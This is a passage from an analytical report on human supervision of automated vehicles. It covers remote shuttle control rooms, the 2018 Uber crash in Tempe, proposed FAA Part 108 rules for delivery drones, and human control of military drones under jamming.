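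In each trial, the researchers removed the amber alert from one vehicle's final stop. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and the rest were ordinary delays that participants should have ignored. Without the alert, participants intervened more often, both at the stops meant to prompt it (p = 0.004) and at the ordinary delays (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The alert had evidently reassured participants, which prevented unnecessary interventions but also some that might have been needed.

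The effect may have another cause. If the border stayed green, it indicated that the vehicle was moving while the video showed it standing still. Participants could reasonably have taken this contradiction for a fault. The stops without an alert also came at the end of each trial, so the effect of removing the alert is hard to separate from the effect of timing.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83), and 54% of their unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting on or off. Participants could not see whether boarding was going normally, and some asked for cabin video or progress messages. Shuttles spend much of the day at stops, so showing supervisors the doors could prevent many unnecessary interventions.

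Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when all is well and no message when it is unsure. That seems unwise for a real control room, where silence could also mean a broken connection or a failed computer. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously" is safer.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the trip from the car's data, the operator's phone records and a camera that faced the operator.

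The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. One glance, on an earlier lap of the same road, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The operator started to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

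The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movement each time. It classified the situation as an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency because the company was concerned about false alarms, and the operator received no alert when that second began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, so the design relied on the operator to notice the danger unaided.

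Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made recording easier. Supervisors could have checked the camera footage but rarely did. In the 11 months to February 2018, their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The company dismissed nine and retrained nine, so it knew the problem was not limited to one operator.

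The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency contributed, as did the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. But the crash is poor evidence that attention fades during a single drive, because the operator had set up the phone before the drive began.

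### Decisions for whoever runs the control room

After the crash, Uber limited work in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The previous limits were ten hours of driving and a break after 4.5. The NTSB welcomed Uber's wider changes but did not measure the effect of the new hours. Two hours is still four times the half-hour limit Bainbridge gives for watching a display where little happens. A cautious manager could move people between monitoring and other work about every half hour. Each new supervisor has to catch up, however, so they should watch alongside the outgoing supervisor for a few minutes. The best interval for remote supervisors is still unknown.

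Bainbridge recommends audible alarms for rare problems, because they can reach a person who is looking elsewhere. Six people with experience of the Newcastle system told Li and colleagues that they would want visual, audible and vibrating alerts if nobody was on board. Researchers at Coventry University report that their participants found clear messages helpful but too many of them distracting. They suggest sound or voice as an alternative but did not test it.

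Vibration has some experimental support. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor simulated cars and drones using screens, a vibrating vest that indicated where hazards were, or both. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and their workload did not rise. Because vibration cannot show what a hazard is, the questionnaire may have measured confidence more than knowledge. Hazards appeared after about ten seconds of automated driving, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether vibration would alert someone who has stopped paying attention after an hour.

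A control room could use a distinctive sound only for requests that need an answer soon and show routine information only on the screen. Staff also need to know when the alarms stop working. They can test the alarms at the start of each shift, and the system can raise a separate alarm if a vehicle stops sending data.

The wording of a question probably matters a great deal, given how closely the Coventry participants followed the vehicles' messages. But the experiment did not compare wordings, and the wrong answer in Austin is a single case whose cause is still unknown. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to ask about one fact at a time and to avoid suggesting an answer. For example, "What are the bus's red lights doing?" could come with the choices "flashing", "off" and "cannot tell". The last choice means a supervisor with a poor view does not have to guess. If they choose it, the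 vehicle should stay where it is.

A company could require two people to agree on any decision that could kill somebody. The NTSB concluded that Uber lost a safeguard when it removed the second person from its cars, but those two people had different tasks and did not judge the same question independently. Suppose each supervisor wrongly answers "go" once in 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 10,000. If half of the mistakes come from a misleading picture that both see, both will be wrong about once in 200. The second supervisor should therefore have a different camera view where possible, and should answer before seeing the first reply. Asking two people takes time and staff, so it suits only rare questions for which the vehicle can wait safely. If the two supervisors disagree, the vehicle should keep waiting.

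Practice on rare events has the best theoretical support. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach operators how a system generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A shuttle company's staff could practise judgment on recorded requests, and would need a realistic driving simulator only if they may drive remotely. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so some exercises should teach people how to investigate unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge also warns against creating extra failures in the live system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

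The British standards body BSI says its 60-page guide, *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), covers how to select, train and assess remote operators and maintain their competence. A company can use it to plan a programme, but how often supervisors need to practise is still an open question. Recording their speed and errors in regular exercises would at least show whether their performance declines between sessions.

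Recording near misses could reveal problems before they lead to a crash. A camera recorded the 26.5-second glance in Tempe, which harmed nobody, about 23 minutes before the fatal one. Uber had encouraged operators to report themselves and each other, but nobody had reported this operator. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. This is a stronger check than waiting for a colleague to complain, although the NTSB gives no figures on how well it works.

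A control room should record late answers, wrong answers that the software rejected, problems that a supervisor noticed before the vehicle detected them, and improvised fixes that make a service look better than it is. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites interviews with 26 safety drivers who took over early and relied on tips from colleagues to cope with defective software. People will record such fixes honestly only if they don't expect to be punished for it, so the company should keep these reports separate from discipline for misconduct such as watching television on duty.

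### Whether better automation makes attention irrelevant

Better automation may not soon make this effort unnecessary. Supervisors' lapses will matter less often if vehicles fail less often, but people also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous failures a year and its supervisors miss 10% of them. If improved software cuts the failures to 20 but the supervisors now miss half, ten still get through, so the improvement has saved work without making anyone safer. Cutting the failures to two would make the fleet safer even if supervisors missed both, but the company would have to show that it had done so.

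A supervisor's attention stops mattering only if the vehicle stays safe when no one responds, even if it fails to detect that it needs help. One expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly wants designers to ensure safety even when they cannot guarantee that a driver is ready. Uber's car did not meet this standard, because its software held back the brakes in an emergency and left the operator to respond.

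Bainbridge's rule is to shut a system down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and a shuttle can often do this by stopping. Under the same rule, an automatic response has to deal with any failure that develops within seconds, and a system without a reliable automatic response should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A shuttle company can test whether a shuttle can safely wait for a supervisor by leaving its requests for help unanswered during runs without passengers. The company should record where the shuttle stops, how long it can safely stay there and what other road users do. It also needs to use a closed track to introduce faults that the software may not recognise, since a shuttle that never requests help would otherwise appear to pass. A slow answer delays the passengers if the shuttle is waiting in a lay-by, but if it stops on a tram track, the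 company still needs an attentive supervisor for that part of the route.

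## Supervising delivery drones

Supervisors of delivery drones do much of their work before take-off, because a drone drains its battery while it waits for an answer. Once it is in the air, they mostly choose from responses that engineers have prepared. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, is about to decide how many supervisors a company needs and whether somebody has to watch every flight.

### From order to return

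Suppose a customer orders cough syrup from a pharmacy eight kilometres away. Software checks that the address is in range and the parcel is light enough. A pharmacy worker packs and loads it, partly because a scale cannot detect a damaged battery inside a closed box. According to *Part 108 Explained*, Pilot Institute's guide for drone pilots, the FAA's proposed rule for flight beyond visual line of sight (Part 108) would require everyone who accepts, packs or loads parcels to train every two years in recognising hazardous materials.

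Much of the route planning happens before any order arrives. Under the proposal, the company would describe the area it wants to serve, roughly how many flights it would make each day, and where drones would take off, land and load. The FAA would have to approve the area, and the company would have to ensure adequate radio coverage there. For each flight, software declares an "operational intent", a block of airspace that the drone will occupy between set times. The software compares this block with other operators' blocks and changes the route or departure time if two overlap. A delivery company may run this service itself or pay a specialist data provider.

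People still have to read aviation notices about temporary restrictions and look for hazards along the route. Software can compare the forecast with the aircraft's wind and rain limits, but it may have no information about a street party under the flight path. The proposal would prohibit flights over large open-air gatherings, so someone at the company has to find out about these events and close the route.

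It makes more sense for software to check each flight and a supervisor to decide whether the launch site should be open than for the supervisor to approve every launch. If a company flies 100 drones and each starts a new trip every half hour, there are 200 launches an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Nobody can check a route, the weather and a battery in that time, so approval would soon become a formality.

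During the flight, software keeps checking that the drone is inside its declared block of airspace, a check that regulators call conformance monitoring. The drone also picks up ADS-B, a radio signal that many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position, and automatically steers away from those aircraft. The supervisor typically has a map of the fleet with alarms for anything unusual, and has nothing to do on most flights.

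At the address, the drone's sensors check the ground before it lowers the parcel on a line, releases it from a low height or lands. Companies would have to tell customers how the delivery works and how to keep clear, but someone other than the customer may be in the garden. A supervisor who has a live picture and is free to look can judge whether a child is about to run under the line.

The drone then flies back, and ground staff inspect it and change or charge the battery. If it comes down somewhere else, the supervisor has to send someone to collect it. The supervisor also has to call the emergency services if the drone is lying in a road or burning. The proposal would require the company's manual to include procedures for retrieving lost drones and reporting accidents.

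### Lost links, low batteries and helicopters

The right response to a problem depends on where the drone is, and each company decides the details for itself. The table shows a sensible arrangement, inferred from what the drone can still do at each stage.

| Problem | Before take-off | Flying out | At the address | Flying back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Do not launch | Continue for a set time, then follow the programmed route home or to another landing site | Go home if a person must approve the drop | Continue home and land |
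| Low battery | Use another drone | Go home, or to the nearest prepared landing site | Leave without delivering | Use the nearest prepared landing site |
| Blocked drop site | Ask the customer for another spot | Change the drop point, if there is an approved alternative | Wait briefly, try the alternative, then take the parcel home | Does not apply |
| Nearby helicopter | Delay the launch | Turn, descend or hold at a safe distance | Stop lowering the parcel and move away | Turn, descend or wait away from the landing site |

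A drone's link to its supervisor may fail for a second or for an hour, and at first nobody knows which. Engineers therefore set a delay before the drone responds to a lost link. If the delay is too short, drones will turn back whenever they pass behind a tall building, but if it is too long, a drone may continue towards a hazard that only its supervisor knows about.

Returning is not always the safest choice. The planned route ahead should be free of other drones, because software has already compared it with their plans. An unexpected return may cross somebody else's block of airspace, so it might be safer for a drone close to its destination to continue and land there.

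A drone's safety after it loses the link to its supervisor also depends on where it gets information about other aircraft. A drone with its own ADS-B receiver and avoidance software can still avoid a helicopter that broadcasts its position. If the information comes from the ground over the same link, the drone loses it along with its supervisor.

A drone's battery limits how long it can wait at a blocked drop site. Suppose the drone carrying the cough syrup uses 4% of its battery per kilometre with the parcel, 3% per kilometre without it and 6% per minute while hovering, and the company wants 20% left on landing. The drone reaches the address, 8 km from home, with 68%. If it delivers the parcel, the flight home takes 24%, which leaves enough for four minutes of hovering. But while the drop site is blocked, the drone must keep enough charge to carry the parcel home, which takes 32%, so it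 can hover for only two minutes and 40 seconds.

A supervisor must answer within that time to help. In the earlier example with 60 shuttles, requests to one supervisor waited an average of 4.5 minutes. Many parked shuttles can wait that long, but this drone would often have left before anyone looked at its picture. It needs a rule for when to give up if no answer comes. A quick answer may then save the delivery, but the company does not have to rely on one for safety.

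The time a supervisor has to respond to an approaching helicopter depends on how early the drone detects it. The proposal would limit drones to 87 knots, about 100 mph. A drone at that speed and a helicopter at 100 knots, flying straight at each other, close at 96 metres a second. A warning at ten kilometres gives the supervisor more than a minute and a half, but one at two kilometres gives only 21 seconds. If the supervisor took 13 seconds to respond, the average in the Coventry simulator, about eight seconds would remain for the command to arrive and the drone to move away. The drone therefore has to avoid the helicopter automatically. The supervisor can be more useful by stopping other launches when an air ambulance is working nearby.

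### Why supervisors choose a response instead of flying

The FAA's proposal would remove hand flying almost entirely. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that sticks, pedals, throttles and hobby-style joysticks would not be acceptable. The person supervising the drone could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen for simple commands, such as a new speed, altitude or heading. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry groups and many operators objected because this restriction effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot.

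The FAA has good reasons not to rely on pilots flying delivery drones by hand. A vehicle at 25 km/h travels 9 metres before it begins to respond to a remote driver. With the same delays and reaction time, a drone at 87 knots travels 58 metres. A pilot flying one drone by hand also has to ignore all the others, and pilots who almost never fly by hand would be out of practice in an emergency.

A joystick would also be less help in a breakdown than it appears, because manual control fails if the drone's computer or motors fail. A drone with several rotors stays level only because its computer adjusts the motors many times a second, and the joystick works by sending commands to that computer.

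The objection is stronger for other work, such as bridge inspection. An inspector looking for cracks under a bridge may need to move a drone half a metre to the left, and no menu of prepared responses will include that exact movement. A delivery supervisor rarely needs such precision and usually only has to decide whether the drone should hold, return or land.

Holding gives the supervisor time but uses battery. Returning brings the drone to staff who can inspect it, but may mean flying over many more people. Landing ends the flight soonest, though the nearest open ground may be a school playground. A useful screen would show which options the battery still allows and what is at each landing site, since the supervisor cannot work these out in a few seconds.

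### One person per drone, unless waived

The current US rule for small drones, Part 107, dates from 2016 and assumes that a person watches the aircraft. Without a waiver, nobody may operate the controls, act as the responsible pilot or serve as the visual observer for more than one drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the supervision of complex operations. This limit is legal rather than technical, though it reflects how much attention direct control takes.

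Flight beyond visual line of sight also needs an individual waiver under Part 107. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, drones could have surveyed long stretches of flooded road or carried supplies to cut-off communities after Hurricane Helene in 2024, but the rule required operators to keep them in view.

Large delivery companies mostly use a different legal route, Part 135, which also governs small airlines and charter companies. By the end of 2025, seven drone operators held certificates under it, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). They include Wing, Zipline and Amazon. Each approval sets its own conditions for how a company may fly, so no single ratio of pilots to drones applies to the whole industry.

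In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use a power from Congress to waive any regulation for a drone operation. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) reports that, unlike applicants for an exemption, applicants for a waiver need not show a benefit to the public. They must still show that the operation would not reduce safety or would be as safe as one that follows the rule. A company that wants one person to oversee more drones could presumably apply for a waiver whatever happens to Part 108, but it would need evidence for its own aircraft and staff.

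### Who would have to watch under Part 108

Part 108 would replace many of these individual permissions with a standard framework. AVweb reported that the final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The details below come from the 2025 proposal and may change in the final rule.

The proposal would move most of the responsibility from the pilot to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety and security of all its drones. Flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and intervene if necessary. Both would undergo security checks but would not need a pilot's licence.

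It is less clear whether a coordinator must be present. The FAA's fact sheet lists both positions as requirements for companies that hold an operating certificate, the stricter of two kinds of authorisation. But Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) describes coordinators as needed only in some cases. According to DroneXL, a company would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one, so if the FAA accepted a design whose instructions didn't, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

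DroneXL's reading is probably the better guide to what the proposal would allow, because DroneXL worked through the full 647-page document and the fact sheet is a summary. This would be a large change. The operations supervisor would still be responsible for the drone, but no one would necessarily watch it or be available to help. Before operating this way, a company should check the final rule and the instructions for the model it plans to fly.

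The manufacturer would also set how many drones one coordinator may oversee and, according to Pilot Institute, would have to state that ratio in its instructions. The FAA says it would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly several drones.

The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, which is a good reason to let it set the limit on how many drones one person supervises. But it also has an incentive to set a high limit, because that makes the aircraft cheaper to operate and therefore easier to sell. Some delivery companies design their own drones, so they could both set the limit and benefit from raising it. The FAA's review is the main protection against an optimistic limit, and the agency ought to ask for tests with a full fleet and ordinary staff.

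Some in the industry think the proposal is too strict. In *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, Zoldi reports complaints from an expert panel at a meeting of the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group. The panel understood the proposal to let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet in some situations but only one drone in others, even when the drones are equally automated. Public safety agencies and utilities that already oversee hundreds of drones centrally under waivers would have to cut back.

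If the panel is right, the distinction is hard to defend, because a supervisor's workload depends on how often the drones need help, not on which paperwork the company has filed. The good safety record of existing operations, which the panel cites, is less convincing without figures for how often people intervened. A fleet can have a good record because its software is reliable or because alert supervisors often intervene, and only reliable software would justify assigning more drones to each supervisor.

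The training requirements are light. A coordinator would need five hours of experience operating the particular model in the previous 12 months, supervised by someone qualified. Five hours is enough to learn the screen and the normal procedure, but it is unlikely to include many lost links, blocked gardens or nearby helicopters unless the company adds simulator exercises.

The limits on working hours are also loose. Staff could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of rest before each shift and one day off a week. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber limited its test drivers to four hours in the driver's seat. Drone staff might not spend all 14 hours monitoring, but the published summaries include no separate limit on time at the screen, so a careful company should set its own.

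### Permitted ratios and actual ratios

A company that says one person can oversee 30 drones may be quoting its legal maximum. The number that person is watching at any moment depends on orders, weather and staffing. It might be four on a quiet morning and close to 30 on a Friday evening. A shift tests whether the limit is safe only when the number is that high and most of the drones need a decision at once, as they could when a storm arrives.

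Fleet size is separate from the number of drones per coordinator. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a limit of 100 active drones for a delivery company that holds a permit, the simpler authorisation. The same limit would apply whether the company had ten coordinators, with ten drones each if the whole fleet were flying, or two, with 50 each. A company would need a certificate for a larger fleet, drones over 55 pounds or flights over more densely populated areas, and would also need a formal safety management system and an approved training programme.

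Part 108 would make the actual ratio of drones to coordinators easier to check, because companies would have to record the date, time and duration of each flight and the name of the person assigned to it. An inspector could then count how many drones each coordinator was overseeing at any moment. A customer such as a hospital could ask for the same calculation in its contract, including the average and the busiest hour of the month.

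The records would contain less information about how much help the drones needed. Companies would report unplanned landings, lost communication, loss of control and property damage over $500. The FAA's list leaves out cases in which a coordinator notices a problem and prevents an accident without any of those events occurring, even though these cases show what would happen if nobody were watching.

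Even a low ratio may not help when many drones have the same problem. Suppose a storm forces 30 drones with the battery use described above to return early to a launch site with six pads. Each pad needs two minutes before it can take another drone. Six drones land immediately and six more land after two minutes. The third group would have to wait four minutes, but a 20% reserve allows only three minutes and 20 seconds of hovering, so the remaining 18 drones need somewhere else to land.

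If a storm forces the company to recall its whole fleet, there may be too few landing pads, and adding coordinators would not fix that. The company has to arrange other landing sites beforehand or launch fewer drones when storms are likely. A person can then decide which drones go where, although software could probably do that faster. Any test of a proposed ratio of drones to coordinators should include a recall of the whole fleet, because a trial on calm days would not reveal the shortage of pads.

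### Who gives way

The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. Drones currently have to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone would usually have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists the exceptions. The drone would still give way to an aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B or another approved device, or that is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also give way in the controlled airspace around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas, which the proposal defines as those within half a mile of a group of 2,500 or more people.

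The requirement to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting would likewise apply only in that controlled airspace and over those crowded areas, according to Adams and Reese's *Part 108 Update*. Elsewhere, a drone may be unable to detect a helicopter that is not broadcasting. The helicopter would then not appear on the coordinator's screen either, so even an attentive coordinator could not respond to it.

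Daleo reports that groups representing private and airline pilots fear the proposal makes flying more dangerous for crewed aircraft. The agricultural pilots' association, NAAA, objects even more strongly, arguing in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. Its members spray crops from just above the fields in sparsely populated areas, where drones would not have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

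The pilots have a strong practical argument against a legal duty to give way to drones, because a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. If a pilot flying at 100 knots first sees an oncoming drone 500 metres away, and the drone is flying at its maximum speed, the pilot has about five seconds to avoid it.

Drone companies reply that radar, cameras or microphones able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position are too expensive, heavy or unreliable for most small drones. They say it would be simpler for crewed aircraft to carry a transmitter. The FAA generally favours this approach, and in its 2026 strategy it calls for ending reliance on pilots "looking out of plexiglass windows" to avoid collisions. Owners of older aircraft answer that many of them cannot reasonably install the equipment, and that drone companies, as the newcomers, should bear the cost of avoiding their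 aircraft.

Portable transmitters could settle part of the argument if they are cheap and work reliably at low altitude. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that more than half of the original comments concerned right of way, and that the FAA reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026, partly to ask about such devices. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. That finding supports the pilots' concern that the FAA could change the right-of-way rules before the technology to make the change safe is ready.

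The basic mistake, according to CSIS, seems to be using population density to estimate how many aircraft are nearby. Density indicates how many people a falling drone might hurt, but crop sprayers and rescue helicopters often fly low over nearly empty land. CSIS would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position wherever the two are likely to meet, and would encourage more aircraft to broadcast. This would cost drone companies more, but it would address the risk of collision. Requiring more human supervisors would address that risk only if they received information that the drone lacked.

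In the European Union, most drone deliveries beyond visual line of sight fall into the "specific" category, for which the company assesses the risk and a national aviation authority grants permission. The standard assessment already scores the danger to people on the ground separately from the danger of a collision in the air. In U-space, the areas that countries designate for heavy drone traffic, crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make themselves electronically visible. The European system takes more work for each approval, but it does not rely on pilots to spot drones that cannot detect their aircraft.

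### The crane in Arizona

In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones struck a crane in Arizona. Cranes are a difficult hazard for delivery companies because they can appear on a route overnight. Federal rules generally require notice of a crane only if it is taller than 200 feet or close to an airport. Delivery drones fly at up to 400 feet, so a route can pass through a crane that appears in no official notice.

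Someone watching the first drone would probably have had too little time to save it. At 60 mph, a drone covers about 350 metres in the 13 seconds a supervisor might need to respond. The supervisor would have to spot a thin boom or cable on a screen from even further away, while also responsible for other drones. A supervisor with only a map would see nothing unusual until the drone stopped moving.

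When a drone hits something, a second drone following one minute behind at 60 mph is still a mile away. That leaves time for a person to notice the loss and order the second drone to hold, if the alarm is clear and the supervisor is not busy. A gap of ten seconds would be too short. Software could do the same job more dependably by closing a route as soon as a drone on it disappears, and reopening it only when a person has found out why. A harmless radio fault would sometimes close a route and delay deliveries, but that is much less serious than losing another aircraft.

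The best chance to protect both drones came before take-off. A worker checking the route that morning could have seen the crane, as could a person or software reviewing pictures from an earlier flight. The proposed Part 108 would require companies to identify and reduce hazards along their routes, but a month-old survey would miss a crane that arrived yesterday. Companies need frequent checks, agreements with local builders and sensors that can detect thin obstacles in flight.

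In other failures, a supervisor can do nothing. If all the motors stop at 200 feet, the drone hits the ground in about three and a half seconds, before most people would have understood the alarm. The company can reduce that danger only by designing and maintaining the aircraft well and by choosing routes over fewer people.

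## Supervising military drones

A delivery drone that loses the link to its supervisor can usually fly home. An attack drone tends to lose its link near the target, because an enemy is jamming the radio, and its engineers may have programmed it to carry on and strike. Human control over that strike then depends on what a person decided before the link was lost.

Flying a drone and using force with it are separate jobs. Software can fly a large drone for hours while a person makes every decision about its weapons. A pilot can steer a small drone by hand for most of its flight and leave the last seconds, including the impact, to software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human involvement in either step. This definition doesn't depend on who flies the aircraft or whether the weapon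 uses AI.

### One strike, function by function

The table divides a strike mission into seven functions. It describes drones in general, and no single model has all of this automation.

| Function | How far it is automated in 2026 | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Some large drones take off and land automatically; crews prepare and launch small attack drones themselves | Whether to launch, and with what warhead |
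| Navigation | Routine where satellite positioning works; software can help where it doesn't | The route, and whether to continue |
| Search | Software can fly a search pattern and flag objects in the video | Where to look, and what deserves a closer look |
| Identification | Software routinely recognises types of object, such as a tank | Whether this particular object is a lawful target, and who is near it |
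| Decision to attack | Technically possible to automate; armies say a person decides | Whether to attack, when and with which weapon |
| Final approach | Software can home in on a target that a person has marked | Whether to break off, if the link still works |
| Damage assessment | Software can compare images from before and after | Whether the attack worked, whom it harmed and whether to strike again |

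CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on military software, reports that target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. It also concludes that no country has fielded a drone that does everything on its own, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Outsiders can seldom tell which account is right, because a video of a strike does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

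Identifying a target takes more than recognising an object. Software may correctly label a lorry but have no way to determine whether it carries ammunition or flour. The law of war requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These judgments can depend on facts that the drone's cameras cannot capture, such as whether there is a school behind the next wall.

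Software in a headquarters may also have picked the target before the drone takes off. CSIS describes systems that combine reports from drones, satellites and other sensors and then assign tasks to whole fleets. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* repeats a Washington Post report that US forces used AI to help find and destroy almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Judging whether people really decided these attacks would require knowing how many people were involved and what they checked.

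### A control station, a cockpit and a small crew near the front

At least two people operate the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, throughout each mission. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground control station that may be thousands of kilometres away, and intelligence staff advise them. The satellite link delays pictures and commands too much for a safe landing by hand, so a separate crew near the runway traditionally handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Automatic take-off and landing can now replace much of that crew's work.

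When the Reaper attacks with a laser-guided missile, the pilot fires and the sensor operator holds a laser spot on the target until impact. If a child walks into view while the missile is still far enough away, the operator can move the spot to open ground and the missile will follow it. The crew keeps some control after firing, but only while its link to the aircraft works and nobody shoots down the slow aircraft.

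An uncrewed wingman is a drone that flies with a crewed fighter and follows instructions from the fighter's pilot. The US Air Force's first two prototypes flew in 2025, so there is still little operational experience with them. A pilot cannot steer a second aircraft while flying their own, so has to give the drone broad instructions, such as to search an area or hold position. In a test in October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed a drone from a tablet in the cockpit.

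The time a pilot spends directing a wingman, called interaction time in the fan-out formula, has to fit into gaps in the pilot's own flying. Those gaps shrink in combat, which is also when the wingman is most likely to find a target and need a response from the pilot. A pilot with several wingmen and ten free seconds could easily end up approving whatever the software proposes.

Small attack drones in Ukraine need more people than either of these. According to CSIS, a typical mission on either side needs a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensors and the jamming, an engineer preparing the warhead and a commander who decides on the attack. That makes three to six people for one drone hitting one target, a fan-out of one-sixth to one-third. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS sees software as the only way to reduce the labour.

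### The last stretch under jamming

A small drone's radio link gets worse as the drone approaches its target, so the picture often breaks up when the pilot needs it to aim. The drone is moving away from its pilot, dropping behind trees or buildings that block the signal, and getting closer to the jammers that defenders place around whatever they want to protect.

Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight to the target. The pilot flies until the target is clear on the screen and then marks it. The software records what the target looks like, finds the same pattern in each new camera image and steers to keep it in the centre. The camera and computer are on the drone, so it can finish the attack after losing its link to the pilot.

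The pilot has to mark the target while the picture is still usable, so if the defenders' jamming reaches farther, the pilot has to decide earlier. The table shows how long a drone travelling at 100 km/h would fly after that decision, and how far a person could walk in that time.

| Distance to target when the pilot marks it | Time until impact | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 25 metres |
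| 1 kilometre | 36 seconds | 50 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 100 metres |

A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away during almost all of that time. If the pilot has no link, the attack continues even if the reason for it has gone. Soldiers beside the target may surrender, or an ambulance may pull up. The marked lorry may drive behind a building, and the software may then follow a similar one that emerges. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but nobody can notice this without a video feed.

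Losing the link also makes damage assessment harder. The pilot's last image comes from before the impact, so the commander needs a second drone to see the result. Without one, the commander may order another strike on a target that the first drone already destroyed, where medics may have arrived by then.

A unit can limit these risks without giving up terminal guidance. It can set a maximum distance for marking a target and use the guidance only where nobody else is likely to arrive. Engineers can make the drone break off when its software can no longer reliably identify the object it is following as the marked target, but the unit then loses the drone and leaves a live warhead on the ground. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot can see and steer until impact, but the fibre limits the drone's range and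 can snag or break. Jamming is a strong reason for some automation, but it does not always force armies to give up human control of the final approach.

The human decision comes earliest with long-range attack drones. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, by CSIS's count. These drones generally fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, perhaps hours before impact. This works for a fixed target such as a power station, but not for a moving column of lorries. To hit moving targets at that range without a communications link, a drone has to search for them itself, and the person who launches it can approve only a type of target and an area.

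### One commander with several aircraft

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tried to reduce the number of people per drone. *GURU* cites the agency's 2019 account, according to which military drones normally had at least one operator per aircraft. In CODE, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials ran without communications or GPS.

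In the CODE trials, the commander set the goals and the aircraft divided the work. With communications off, the aircraft had to rely on the commander's earlier instructions, and the commander could neither see nor correct a mistake. The trials are good evidence that a group of aircraft can continue a mission without help, but weaker evidence about supervision, because supervision had stopped in the most impressive ones. The commander of the 100 robots at Fort Campbell also worked mostly through groups, but could still communicate with them.

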